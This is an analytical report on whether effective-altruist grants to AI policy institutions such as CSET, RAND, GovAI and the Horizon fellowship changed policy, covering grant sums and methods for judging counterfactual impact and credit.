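# Did Effective Altruist Funding of AI Policy Institutions Change Policy?

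## The grants, the institutions they paid for, and the question of what changed

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence to find and fund the ways of doing the most good per unit of money or effort. They have focused mostly on cheap, proven help for people alive now, such as malaria prevention, and on protection against rare disasters on an enormous scale, which many of them think advanced artificial intelligence could cause. The largest funder in this tradition is Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy investigates and recommends grants, and Good Ventures usually pays them. The couple have given away more than $4 billion, the largest share of it for global health, according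 to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Tuna prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label" of effective altruism, whose reputation suffered from its ties to Sam Bankman-Fried, the jailed cryptocurrency magnate.

### Why the funder turned to AI policy

Open Philanthropy began working on AI in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. It was interested in what it called "transformative AI", meaning systems that could bring changes at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution. In 2016 it estimated at least a 10% chance that such systems would arrive by 2036, which Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, recall felt bold at the time. They also say that the funder expected AI to turn out well on the whole, but wanted to work on the worst cases because companies have weak commercial reasons to spend money on preventing them.

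Open Philanthropy did not know which policies would help. In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its grantmaking on AI governance, asked whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it, for instance by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He had the same doubt about speeding up AI development. So Open Philanthropy funded academic research, new institutions that could study policy responses, and training programmes, and it gave grantees a lot of freedom. Some grantees disagreed with each other about what the risks were, which Berger and Oehlsen consider a strength of the approach.

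This history makes the grants hard to judge, because Open Philanthropy was mostly paying for better-informed government rather than for a particular policy whose adoption could be checked later. Its preferences have since become more definite. Berger and Oehlsen name California's SB 53, a law on the safety practices of large AI developers, among the efforts they find valuable, though they add that the funder has paid for only some of those efforts.

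### Four recipients

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington that studies the security implications of new technologies, especially AI. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch it under Jason Matheny, who had directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Open Philanthropy supported the grant partly because of Matheny's standing in Washington. It also thought that national security officials focused too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents or arms races, and that good advice could broaden their view. It called the grant an "excellent bet" within its hits-based approach, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. But it worried that CSET might do harm by drawing regulators to AI too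 early, and it expected to reconsider its support if Matheny left. Matheny left for the White House and later went to RAND, but Open Philanthropy kept funding CSET under Dewey Murdick, who had been CSET's director of data science.

RAND is a far older and larger research organisation. The Air Force general Henry "Hap" Arnold created it in 1946 to keep the United States ahead in technology, and it became an independent nonprofit two years later with help from the Ford Foundation (*How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy's Most Important Partners*). After Matheny became its president, Open Philanthropy made several gifts to be spent at his discretion. He put the $5.5 million given in April 2023 into a technology policy training programme and a research fund for policymakers' questions (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*). The $10.5 million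 given that October also went to RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*). Two later gifts of $2.5 million each had similar uses (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*). Matheny gave all $6 million from an August 2024 gift to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*).

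The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) researches how governments and companies should handle AI and helps people enter the field. It began inside the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In July 2018, Open Philanthropy recommended up to £13.4 million over three years for the institute. That award covered biosecurity as well as AI, and GovAI may have benefited from it before its first grant under its own name, $450,000 in 2020. Open Philanthropy then funded mainly field-building at GovAI, and gave it general support every year from 2023 to 2025. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* lists research and a "talent pipeline" as the grant's purposes.

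The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a fellowship that places specialists in AI and biotechnology in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. It grew out of Open Philanthropy's own technology policy fellowship. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists 15 fellows and $2.87 million for their training, year-long placements and programme administration. Five fellows went to government, including one to the Pentagon's policy office and two to the Senate. The other ten went to think tanks and similar nonprofits, including one to CSET. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, puts the number placed since then at more than 50 in its donor appeal *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

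### The sums

The table sets out the awards from the funder's own grant pages. It combines some GovAI grants of the same period.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated use | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Launch, over five years | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8,000,000 | General support | Good Ventures |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38,920,000 | General support, over three years | Good Ventures |
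| RAND | April 2023 | $5,500,000 | Training programme, research fund | Good Ventures |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10,500,000 | As above, plus graduate school and China centre | Good Ventures |
| RAND | April 2024 | $2,500,000 | Training programme, research fund | Good Ventures |
| RAND | July 2024 | $5,000,000 | Several initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | August 2024 | $6,000,000 | Technology and Security Policy Center | Good Ventures |
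| RAND | May 2025 | $2,500,000 | As in October 2023 | Good Ventures |
| GovAI | 2020 | $450,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | Between 2020 and 2023 | $2,607,332 | Field-building, a workshop, a research assistant | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | 2023 | $3,000,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | 2024 | $2,500,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | November 2024 | $1,000,000 | General support (two grants) | Open Philanthropy |
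| GovAI | February 2025 | $3,436,820 | General support and field-building | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | June 2025 | $2,800,000 | General support | Good Ventures |
| Horizon | January 2022 | $2,869,940 | First cohort of fellows | Good Ventures |

These awards total about $152.6 million. CSET received two thirds of that ($101.9 million), RAND $32 million and GovAI $15.8 million. The true totals are higher, because the table omits a May 2025 award to GovAI that Good Ventures mentions and the money Horizon received after its first cohort.

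Press figures for CSET differ. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported a grant of $42 million, but the funder's page for August 2021 lists $38.92 million. The Hoya also put CSET's funding since 2019 at over $100 million, which covers all three rounds. Other accounts give $97 million, the sum of the founding $55 million and The Hoya's $42 million without the $8 million round in between. CSET also has other donors, including the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, so its total income differs from the total of one funder's grants.

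Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a profile compiled from US foundations' tax returns, lists nine grants from Good Ventures worth $39.3 million in 2023 and 2024, compared with $29.5 million in the table for the same years. The most likely explanation for the difference is biosecurity funding. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $14 million gift to RAND for that work, and Good Ventures may have paid it in instalments. Good Ventures accounts for nearly four fifths of the foundation money the profile records for RAND, but RAND gets most of its funding from government research contracts, which these tax returns don't cover.

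The $2.87 million for Horizon's first cohort is a small part of the funding shown in the filings. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* counts $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts that let people give without being named in the recipient's public record, so the filings don't show whose money that was.

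The table's last entry dates from June 2025, and the funder has become busier since. It directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, its largest year, according to a copy of its home page kept by Longterm Wiki. In September 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) described a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. That grant exceeds all six RAND gifts in the table. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call published the same month for people to found AI safety initiatives, opens with the warning that the world "is not ready for transformative AI". *Horizon Fellowship 2027 for Emerging Tech Experts (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) reported that Horizon was taking applications for its 2027 fellows over the summer.

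### How a grant could reach a law

Research is the most visible route to influencing policy. A think tank publishes an analysis, an official or a congressional aide reads it, and some of it ends up in a rule or a bill. CSET had produced more than 120 reports when The Hoya's article appeared. Murdick, its director, said long-term money let his staff look for the problems most relevant to agencies and Congress and spend enough time on them to learn things that are "not easily available".

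Institutions can also advise policymakers in person, through briefings, testimony and seats on official bodies. CSET's founding plan included briefings to give policymakers practical options, and Matheny was already a member of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. In-person advice leaves less evidence of its influence, because officials who change their minds in a meeting rarely write down why.

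Some people go into government themselves, as Matheny did when he moved from CSET to the White House, and the fellowships exist to place more people there. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 makes this much easier by letting universities and nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies for a limited time. The home institution can keep paying some or all of the salary, so a grant to a think tank can support someone who drafts policy inside a department.

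The slowest way to influence policy is to enlarge the pool of trained staff that agencies, companies and other think tanks can hire from for decades. Founders Pledge argues for this approach because fewer than 1% of people with new AI doctorates enter government, where hiring is slow and pay is poor. GovAI's training work and RAND's graduate school also add to the pool. CSET did so on a smaller scale through the 70 or so Georgetown students who had worked on its reports.

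The routes are hard to separate because the institutions share people. Helen Toner advised policymakers and grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, studied China's AI industry as an affiliate of GovAI, and then became CSET's first director of strategy. If she influenced a decision in Washington, one could credit any of the three institutions, or none, since she might have had the same influence in another job.

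Open Philanthropy dealt with a small version of this problem in Vermont. In 2014 the state passed a law requiring a report on the consequences of legalising marijuana. It had found only $20,000 for the report, and a RAND researcher thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000. Good Ventures paid the remaining $103,000. In its write-up of the grant, *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*, Open Philanthropy conceded that the law guaranteed a report either way, and that its money was buying a better one by more experienced researchers. It wrote this after RAND had published the study, but had not tried to assess the study's effect on policy in Vermont or elsewhere.

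The AI grants cost more than a thousand times as much and raise the same question of what governments would have done without them. Admirers of CSET, the Georgetown think tank, credit its research on the semiconductor industry with helping to bring about the October 2022 US controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Sceptics reply that Washington had been tightening its restrictions on Chinese technology companies since 2019, for its own reasons, and would probably have imposed similar controls without CSET.

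## What it means for a grant to have changed a policy

In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser opened Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* with a success from another field, the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991. The Soviet Union was falling apart with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory, and the Act provided American money and expertise to secure and dismantle them. By 2013 the programme had disposed of more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had funded the task force behind *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a report by Ash Carter of Harvard and several colleagues about what might happen to the arsenal. Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter together with the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Carter helped their staff to draft the law. At a White House forum in 1995, Nunn said the report had "an astounding effect".

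But in his footnotes, Muehlhauser quotes a book by Carter and William Perry, a Stanford scholar who attended the same meeting. They recalled that Nunn, Lugar and their aides already "were working on a similar scheme". Carter and Perry had reason to stress their own part in the law, so their admission deserves some weight.

The historian Benjamin Soskis reviewed the evidence in *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013), which Open Philanthropy hosts on its website. In autumn 1991, Nunn and the congressman Les Aspin proposed spending part of the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union. The White House gave them little support, many members of Congress saw the plan as charity for an old enemy, and Nunn and Aspin withdrew it in mid-November. Six days later Carter gave his briefing. Two days after that he repeated it to 16 senators over breakfast, and before the end of the month the Senate approved the Nunn-Lugar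 plan by 86 votes to 8. Several senators had changed their minds within about two weeks.

Other things besides Carter's briefing happened between the failed proposal and the law. Lugar, a Republican, had joined Nunn, a Democrat. Four Soviet visitors, one of them a deputy minister for atomic energy, had just been in Washington asking for help storing and dismantling the weapons, and Lugar later suggested that warnings from Russian leaders had prompted the law. These events weaken the case of some writers on the episode, who treat the failed proposal as a control because the Senate and the danger were the same both times. Soskis concluded that Congress might have passed something similar without the foundations, but "almost undoubtedly not as fast". Speed mattered a great deal because the Soviet Union ceased to exist that December.

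### From the grant to the good it does

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. Estimating it for a policy grant requires asking whether another funder would have paid, whether other people would have done the same work, whether the policy would have happened anyway, whether it lasted, and whether it did any good. A bad enough answer to any one of these questions can reduce the impact to zero.

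Carnegie was not the only possible funder in 1991. MacArthur and the W. Alton Jones Foundation supported work on the same problem, and Soskis could not establish whether the scholars could have managed on their universities' money alone. If another donor would have funded them, the real effect of Carnegie's grant was whatever that donor did with the money instead. Even without another donor, someone else may have been able to do the scholars' work. Nunn's own staff knew the subject well and had a written plan before they met Carter.

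A policy is overdetermined when several causes are each enough to bring it about, so that removing any one of them would not prevent it. If the Soviet visitors and Carter would each have persuaded the Senate alone, then neither made a counterfactual difference, although both were persuasive.

More often, the policy would have come later without the grant, and the grant speeds it up. The value of the speed-up depends on how much would have been lost by waiting. Suppose a policy would do equal good in each of 20 years and then expire on a fixed date. A grant that brings it forward by two years adds two years of benefit, a tenth of what the policy would otherwise have done. If the danger is greatest at the start, as it was with the Soviet weapons, a speed-up of a few months may be worth far more than that.

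A policy also has to last. Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, who had worked for a large foundation, discuss this in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), an article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They borrow the term "policy durability" from the political scientist Eric Patashnik, who used it for whether a reform lasts or becomes a basis for further change. Airline deregulation lasted despite strong opposition because it created forces that kept it in place. The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 looked momentous when it passed, but was gradually undone over the following years. Congress "variously expanded and curtailed" Nunn-Lugar, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda*. An evaluator who considers only whether a bill passed will therefore overrate many grants.

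Finally, the policy may do harm. Sign uncertainty is doubt about whether reaching a goal would make the world better or worse, and it reduces the value of a grant much more than the risk of simple failure does. Muehlhauser gave the example of a $1 million grant. If it has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, its expected value is 40 units. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20, and each unit of benefit costs $50,000 instead of $25,000. So even a hits-based funder has to worry about whether its grants do good or harm. Critics doubted that even the Nunn-Lugar Act did good, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an attack on it as a wasteful and dangerous illusion.

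### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a funder gives $55 million to a new think tank. The sum matches CSET's founding grant, but every other number here is made up. The think tank raises one policy's chance of adoption from 40% to 50%. There is a 20% chance that another funder would have paid for it otherwise. Governments reverse half of such policies soon after adopting them, and a reversed policy has no effect. The policy has a 70% chance of doing good and a 30% chance of doing an equal amount of harm.

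The think tank adds 0.1 to the policy's chance of adoption. There is a 0.8 chance that nobody else would have funded the think tank, and a 0.5 chance that the policy survives. The policy has a 0.7 chance of doing good and a 0.3 chance of doing equal harm, which reduces its expected value to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of its full value. The grant is therefore worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.016, or 1.6%, of what the policy would be worth if it were certain to last and to do good. That value has to exceed about $3.4 billion for the grant to recover $55 million.

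The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Starting value | Worse case | Policy must be worth | Better case | Policy must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the policy's chance | 10 points | 2 points | $17.2 billion | 30 points | $1.1 billion |
| Chance that another funder would have paid | 20% | 60% | $6.9 billion | 0% | $2.8 billion |
| Share of such policies reversed | 50% | 80% | $8.6 billion | 10% | $1.9 billion |
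| Chance that the policy does good | 70% | 55% | $13.8 billion | 90% | $1.7 billion |

Because the four factors multiply, halving any one of them doubles the value the policy needs. They differ in how far each could plausibly be wrong. The possibility of another funder matters least here, since even certainty that nobody else would have paid lowers the threshold by only a fifth.

The rise in the policy's chance of passing matters far more and is the hardest to know. Researchers can observe only whether a policy passes, and a single result is almost as compatible with a chance of 40% as with one of 50%. To have a good chance of telling the two apart, they would need nearly 400 policies backed by such a think tank and as many comparable policies without that backing. A funder who claims that a grant added ten percentage points is therefore making a judgement, and another informed person could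 reasonably estimate an increase of two.

If we are 70% confident that a policy does good, it keeps 0.4 of its value. At 65% it keeps 0.3, so a drop of five percentage points removes a quarter of the grant's value. At 50% the expected value is zero, and the grant isn't justified however valuable the policy would be if it worked. Below 50% the expected effect is negative, and raising the other inputs, such as the think tank's influence, increases the expected harm.

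The example also assumes that the inputs are independent, which they may not be. Governments might repeal harmful policies more readily than good ones. If 60% of the good policies survive but only about 27% of the harmful ones, half of all policies still survive, but the survivors are better on average and the threshold falls to about $2 billion. If a harmful policy instead creates an industry that lobbies to keep it, the threshold rises. Counting a replaceable grant as worth nothing is also a little harsh, because the funder that would have replaced it keeps its money and may spend it well.

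Open Philanthropy traditionally looked for grants that did far better than break even, with benefits worth 100 times their cost, although in 2020 it had not decided what threshold to use for work of this kind. At 100 times the cost, the policy in the example would have to be worth about $344 billion. That is a large sum for an ordinary regulation but a small one for a policy that prevents a catastrophe, so people who disagree about the danger from AI will disagree about the grant even if they accept every other number.

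### Who gets the credit

Soskis quotes an official who had worked with Carter's team at Harvard and who described the Nunn-Lugar Act as the product of three things. Without the team's findings, Congress might have had nothing to put into its response. Without the senators' skill, the scholars would never have got their ideas into law. And without relationships built up beforehand, largely at meetings that foundations paid for, the scholars and senators might never have met. If that is right, the scholars, the senators and the foundations were each necessary, so each could claim 100% of the credit for the law, and the claims would add up to 300%.

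Joey Savoie, who ran a charity in the effective altruism movement, warned in *Triple counting impact in EA* (2018) that several charities can take credit for the same impact. He compared the movement to the World Health Organization in the 1990s, when separate teams estimated deaths from separate diseases and counted some of the same deaths more than once. In his example, four charities each spend $500 persuading the same person to give $1,000 to a good cause. Each charity reports that it doubled its money, but together they have spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

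It is just as easy to make the opposite error and assign too little credit. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus independently at around the same time, so mathematics would have had it even if one of them had never worked on it. Each therefore had a counterfactual impact of zero, and their impacts sum to zero even though together they account for the whole invention. Nuño Sempere uses this example in *Shapley values* (2019) to argue that people who care about impact should measure it with the Shapley value, a tool from cooperative game theory named after Lloyd Shapley.

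A party's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the total when the parties join a project one at a time, taken over every possible order of joining. Three parties can join in six orders. If all three are necessary, the policy appears only when the last one joins, so that party gets all the credit for that order. Each party comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third. If there are two parties and either is enough, the first to join gets all the credit. Each joins first in one of the two orders, so each gets a half. The shares always add up to the total, parties in identical positions get identical shares, and a party that never adds anything gets nothing.

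Sempere's case for using Shapley values is mostly about coordination. Suppose 20 people can either join a project worth 100 units, which fails if anyone is missing, or work alone on projects worth 10 units each. If they consider only counterfactual impact, each will credit the joint project with 100 units and choose it over working alone. Together they will produce 100 units, when they could have produced 200 by working separately. If they use Shapley values, they will work alone, because each person's share of the joint project is only 5 units. Policy funders could make the same mistake if they all join a coalition in which each of them can claim to be indispensable. Some of Sempere's readers had few reservations about the method, and the forum essay *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about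 cooperative work.

Others in the movement dispute this, replying that it was a mistake to add up counterfactual impacts. Asking what would have happened without the foundation is a different question from asking what would have happened without the scholars, because each question removes one party and leaves the other in place. The answers therefore need not add up to 100%. Donors also have to make decisions given what others are already prepared to do. If a think tank and a group of officials are ready to act and lack only money, a grant brings about the whole policy, and valuing it at a third of the policy could lead the donor to turn down a very good opportunity.

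Overdetermination makes the objection stronger. Suppose that 100 groups campaign for a law and any 50 of them would have been enough. Each group's Shapley value is 1% of the law, but a donor who funded only one group made no difference to whether the law passed.

Sempere himself shows that the shares also depend on who counts as a party. In one of his invented cases, the Indian government pays for vaccines, and a charity sends reminders that lead another 500,000 people to get vaccinated. The charity's share is 250,000 people if the government is one party, but about 45,000 for the same work if the government is ten agencies and each is necessary. In Washington, one could count the Senate as one party or as 100. Every additional party also doubles the number of possible combinations, so an exact calculation soon becomes impractical.

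These objections are convincing when a funder is deciding whether to make a grant, because it needs to know what the grant will change. Shapley values are more useful afterwards, as a check when several organisations claim credit for the same law. Even then, a funder that supported all of them can more simply treat its grants as a single decision and ask what would have happened without any of them. Open Philanthropy would compare the actual world with one in which it never funded CSET, RAND, GovAI or the fellowships, instead of asking each grantee what percentage of the credit it deserves.

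### Tracing causes in a single case

All these calculations depend on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe for a single law. *Monitoring and evaluation of policy influence and advocacy* (Tsui, Hearn and Young, 2014), written for the Gates Foundation to help it assess its own advocacy, distinguishes attribution, which assigns a change to one actor, from contribution, which claims only that the actor was among the causes. Tsui, Hearn and Young argue that advocates can't follow established practice the way hospital planners can. Advocates have to change their aims at short notice, many other people are pushing for or against the same policy, and the same tactic can work one year and fail the next. For these reasons, evaluators often claim only contribution.

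Contribution analysis is a way of testing such a claim without an experiment. Kane, Levine and colleagues, in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, describe six steps and add a seventh. The evaluator

1. states the question about cause and effect;
2. writes down the theory of change, the steps by which the work was supposed to lead to the result, along with its weak points and the rival explanations;
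3. gathers the evidence that already exists;
4. assembles the claim and looks for problems with it;
5. seeks more evidence where the claim is weak;
6. revises the claim;
7. uses the result to improve the programme.

The method's main strength is that it makes the evaluator name the rivals before weighing the evidence.

For Nunn-Lugar, the theory of change would be that the foundations paid for a study, the study alarmed the senators, and the senators passed a law. Rival explanations for the law are Nunn's existing interest, the appeals from the Soviet visitors and the switch to a bipartisan sponsor. Soskis reached roughly the fourth step. He judged that the study played a major part and listed what he still had to find out, including how much of it ended up in the law and whether the scholars had needed the foundations' money. He also found little detail on the decade of grants through which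 Carnegie and MacArthur had built up a community of arms control experts. An evaluator who looked only at the November briefing would miss this slower work, yet the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says it took years of educational efforts in Congress to change enough minds.

Process tracing tests a single causal claim by comparing the evidence we would expect if it were true with the evidence we would expect if a rival claim were true. Tsui and colleagues include it among their methods for understanding causes, with four tests from the political scientist David Collier. The tests differ in whether the evidence must exist if the claim is true, and whether it could exist if the claim is false. The table applies them to the claim that Carter's briefing won over the Senate.

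| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it doesn't | Example from 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | The claim becomes slightly likelier | The claim becomes slightly less likely | Nunn praised the report years later |
| Hoop | The claim survives, and so may its rivals | The claim is almost certainly false | The senators heard Carter's findings before they voted |
| Smoking-gun | The claim is almost certainly true | Little changes | Private letters in which opponents of the aid say that Carter changed their minds |
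| Doubly decisive | The claim is true and its rivals fail | The claim is false | A full record of each senator's reasons for switching, with Carter's findings as the main one |

The claim passes its hoop test, because Carter briefed 16 senators shortly before the vote. The briefing is weaker evidence than it seems, since the Soviet visitors had also seen senators by then. Nunn's praise is only slight evidence, because politicians often praise experts who agreed with them, and he was speaking at an event about how science and technology help to keep the peace. The strongest evidence is Nunn and Lugar's own account of the breakfast. They wrote that their colleagues, once they knew Carter's analysis, agreed that hostility to Soviet aid mattered much less than the danger. This comes close to a smoking gun, although Nunn and Lugar were describing their colleagues' reasons and had worked hard to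 persuade them.

The law kept many of the provisions that Nunn and Aspin had put into their failed proposal before Carter's briefing, so his report seems more likely to have won votes for the policy than to have supplied it. An account published by the Commonwealth Club, a public affairs forum in California, nevertheless holds that foundation-funded scholars at Harvard and Stanford conceived the whole approach.

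An evaluator can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose she starts with a 30% belief that the briefing was decisive, which is odds of 30 to 70. She then finds evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. She multiplies the 30 by three, and the odds become 90 to 70, or 56%, which is only slightly better than even. A second piece of evidence of the same strength would raise her belief to 79%, but only if it is independent of the first, which a second memoir repeating the same story would not be.

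The same arithmetic shows why failing a hoop test weakens a claim more than passing one strengthens it. Suppose a certain meeting had a 95% chance of taking place if the claim is true and a 50% chance if it is false. If she finds that the meeting took place, her confidence in the claim rises from 30% to 45%, and if she finds that it didn't, her confidence falls to 4%.

The conclusion still depends on the starting figure, and two honest evaluators can choose very different ones. An evaluator who knows that most campaigns achieve nothing will start low, while one who heard the story from the people who ran the campaign will usually start high. Memoirs and interviews come mostly from participants, who know more about their own meetings than about those they missed.

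### Judging organisations instead of projects

Teles and Schmitt doubt that anyone can evaluate advocacy project by project. Their main example compares two American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform spent decades and hundreds of millions of dollars on research, coalitions and local organising, and Congress passed a law in 2010. Supporters of a cap on carbon emissions ran a similar campaign for more than a decade, won over large businesses and had an Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. The health campaign may have been better or just luckier, so an evaluator who treated its tactics as best practice could be wrong about why it succeeded. Opponents also learn, so a tactic that worked well once tends to work less well the next time.

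Teles later returned to the point when the consultancy Firetail interviewed him and Schmitt for *A shield not a sword*. He compared politics to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, except that the advocate wants the gun to fire. The chambers spin every day, and the hammer almost always falls on an empty one. An advocate has to have a bullet loaded for the rare day when it doesn't, but nobody can tell from the result how well the advocate prepared. People "almost always overinterpret moments of political success", he said, because a group with a terrible strategy can still be there when an opportunity comes.

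Teles and Schmitt recommend that funders spread their grants widely, judge the return on all of them together over as long a period as possible, and accept that much of the money will seem wasted. They also suggest that funders evaluate advocates instead of acts of advocacy, by asking whether an organisation can read a changing situation and adapt to it, whether it recruits good people, and whether others in its field listen to it. Losing young staff to more prominent institutions can count in an organisation's favour, because it may be training people for the whole field, which is what a fellowship or talent programme sets out to do. They compare the good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who pieces together a picture from sources she knows to be biased and incomplete, and they admire conservative foundations whose staff read their grantees' work closely instead of demanding metrics.

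This is sensible advice for a funder deciding whether to renew a grant, and it suits Open Philanthropy's habit of giving general support. But it doesn't remove the problem of cause and effect, because the return on a portfolio is the sum of what its grants achieved. If nobody can tell whether any one of them changed a law, nobody can work out the total. Averaging helps only when there are many grants of similar size, so that luck evens out. Two thirds of the money in the previous section's table went to CSET, so judging that portfolio largely means judging one think tank.

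Their approach also requires outsiders to trust the evaluator. Teles and Schmitt admit that an organisation's peers judge it too harshly when they compete with it for money and too kindly when they are its friends. An evaluator with good contacts can allow for this, but a sceptic can't check whether she has. The problem is worse in AI policy, because many of the people who know these institutions best have worked for one of them or received money from the same funder.

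## Experiments and large-sample studies of advice to lawmakers

Anyone explaining a single law needs some initial belief about how often advice changes policy, and experiments can give that belief a firmer basis. If a researcher randomly chooses which lawmakers receive advice, those who do and those who don't will differ in other respects only by chance. In a large enough sample, any clear difference in what the two groups do afterwards is the effect of the advice.

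### Getting a legislator's attention

The experiment closest to the work of an AI think tank took place in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who run an AI governance lab at Purdue University, worked with a think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. They published the results in the *Policy Studies Journal* and explained the design in a shorter account on a London School of Economics blog, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024).

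They wrote six versions of the email and assigned them at random. Some told a story, such as the growing competition between the US and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral information about AI with a fact sheet. The emails also differed in whether they stressed the economic and geopolitical side of AI or its social and ethical side. The control group received only some background on the think tank and a link to its website. The emails included an invitation to a webinar for state legislators that December.

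Legislators counted as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. The stories raised engagement by 30% over the control email, and the fact-based emails raised it by about as much. Legislators of both parties responded to ethical concerns as readily as to economic ones.

The 30% is a relative increase. If 10% of legislators would have engaged with the control email, for example, 13% would have engaged with a story. The comparison may also overstate the effect of stories, because an email with an arresting story offers more to click on than one with a link to an organisation's home page. Clicking is a very early step. The experiment did not test whether anyone voted differently, introduced a bill or remembered the material a month later, so it provides no evidence about effects on laws.

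Schiff and Schiff's study also does not test the effect of effective altruist funding. They describe their partner as a leading non-partisan AI think tank but do not name it or its funders.

The finding that stories and facts drew similar attention is a little awkward for institutions that mainly offer expertise. Schiff and Schiff had expected technical information to matter a great deal on such a complicated subject, and they note that governments have set up task forces and fellowships on the same assumption. But a legislator who opens an email because it describes a wrongful arrest may still rely on a specialist when drafting the bill.

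Legislators in well-staffed legislatures engaged much more than those in states where the legislature meets for only a month or so a year. This suggests that Congress, which has far more staff than any state legislature, would be receptive. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI law also engaged more, so advice may get the most attention while an issue is new. AI is no longer new, and it has become more partisan. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, combines a survey with a case study of state legislatures to examine how an issue that at first looked bipartisan became partisan. The 2021 result could therefore overstate the response that the same emails would get today.

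### Changing a position

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, tried to change legislators' minds about particular bills. He worked for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, in a Southern state he does not name. In *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, an interview published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, he says he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators. He picked four of the bills at random for each legislator.

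This design yields many observations from a small group. Seventy-five legislators and 16 bills make 1,200 legislator-bill pairs, and Zelizer gave briefings for about 300 of them. Each legislator's position on the four briefed bills can be compared with their position on the other twelve, so differences between legislators in party, ideology or temperament cancel out. The outcome was whether a legislator supported a bill, which is much closer to policy than a click.

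Zelizer found that legislators responded to the briefings. According to the Niskanen Center interview, lawmakers also take cues from their best-informed colleagues and change their minds when those colleagues do. If so, comparing briefed and unbriefed legislators will understate the full effect, because some of the unbriefed ones have heard the message second-hand. A think tank may then need to persuade only the few members whom others trust on the subject.

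The conditions favoured persuasion, though. Zelizer represented a caucus, which probably got him a better hearing than an outside analyst would have had. The bills were already on the agenda, whereas a think tank often wants lawmakers to take up something they have never considered. A legislator also risks very little by supporting a bill that is unlikely to reach a vote.

### Changing a policy

The best experimental evidence on adopted policies comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy*, by the economists Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini (American Economic Review, 2021), reports two experiments with a total of 2,150 municipalities. In the first, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluation studies, and they changed their beliefs when they heard them. They valued studies with larger samples more highly, but on average did not distinguish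 between research from rich and poor countries.

In the second experiment, the economists told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This raised by ten percentage points the probability that a mayor's municipality would send such letters. That is a large effect for a short presentation, and it is an effect on what governments did.

The result is a poor guide to what would happen in Washington. Reminder letters are cheap, raise revenue and face little opposition, and a mayor can introduce them without asking a legislature. The economists also chose a policy that good evidence already supported. Such evidence is seldom available in AI policy, and a think tank can hardly give officials an equally clear finding when specialists disagree about whether a rule would do good or harm.

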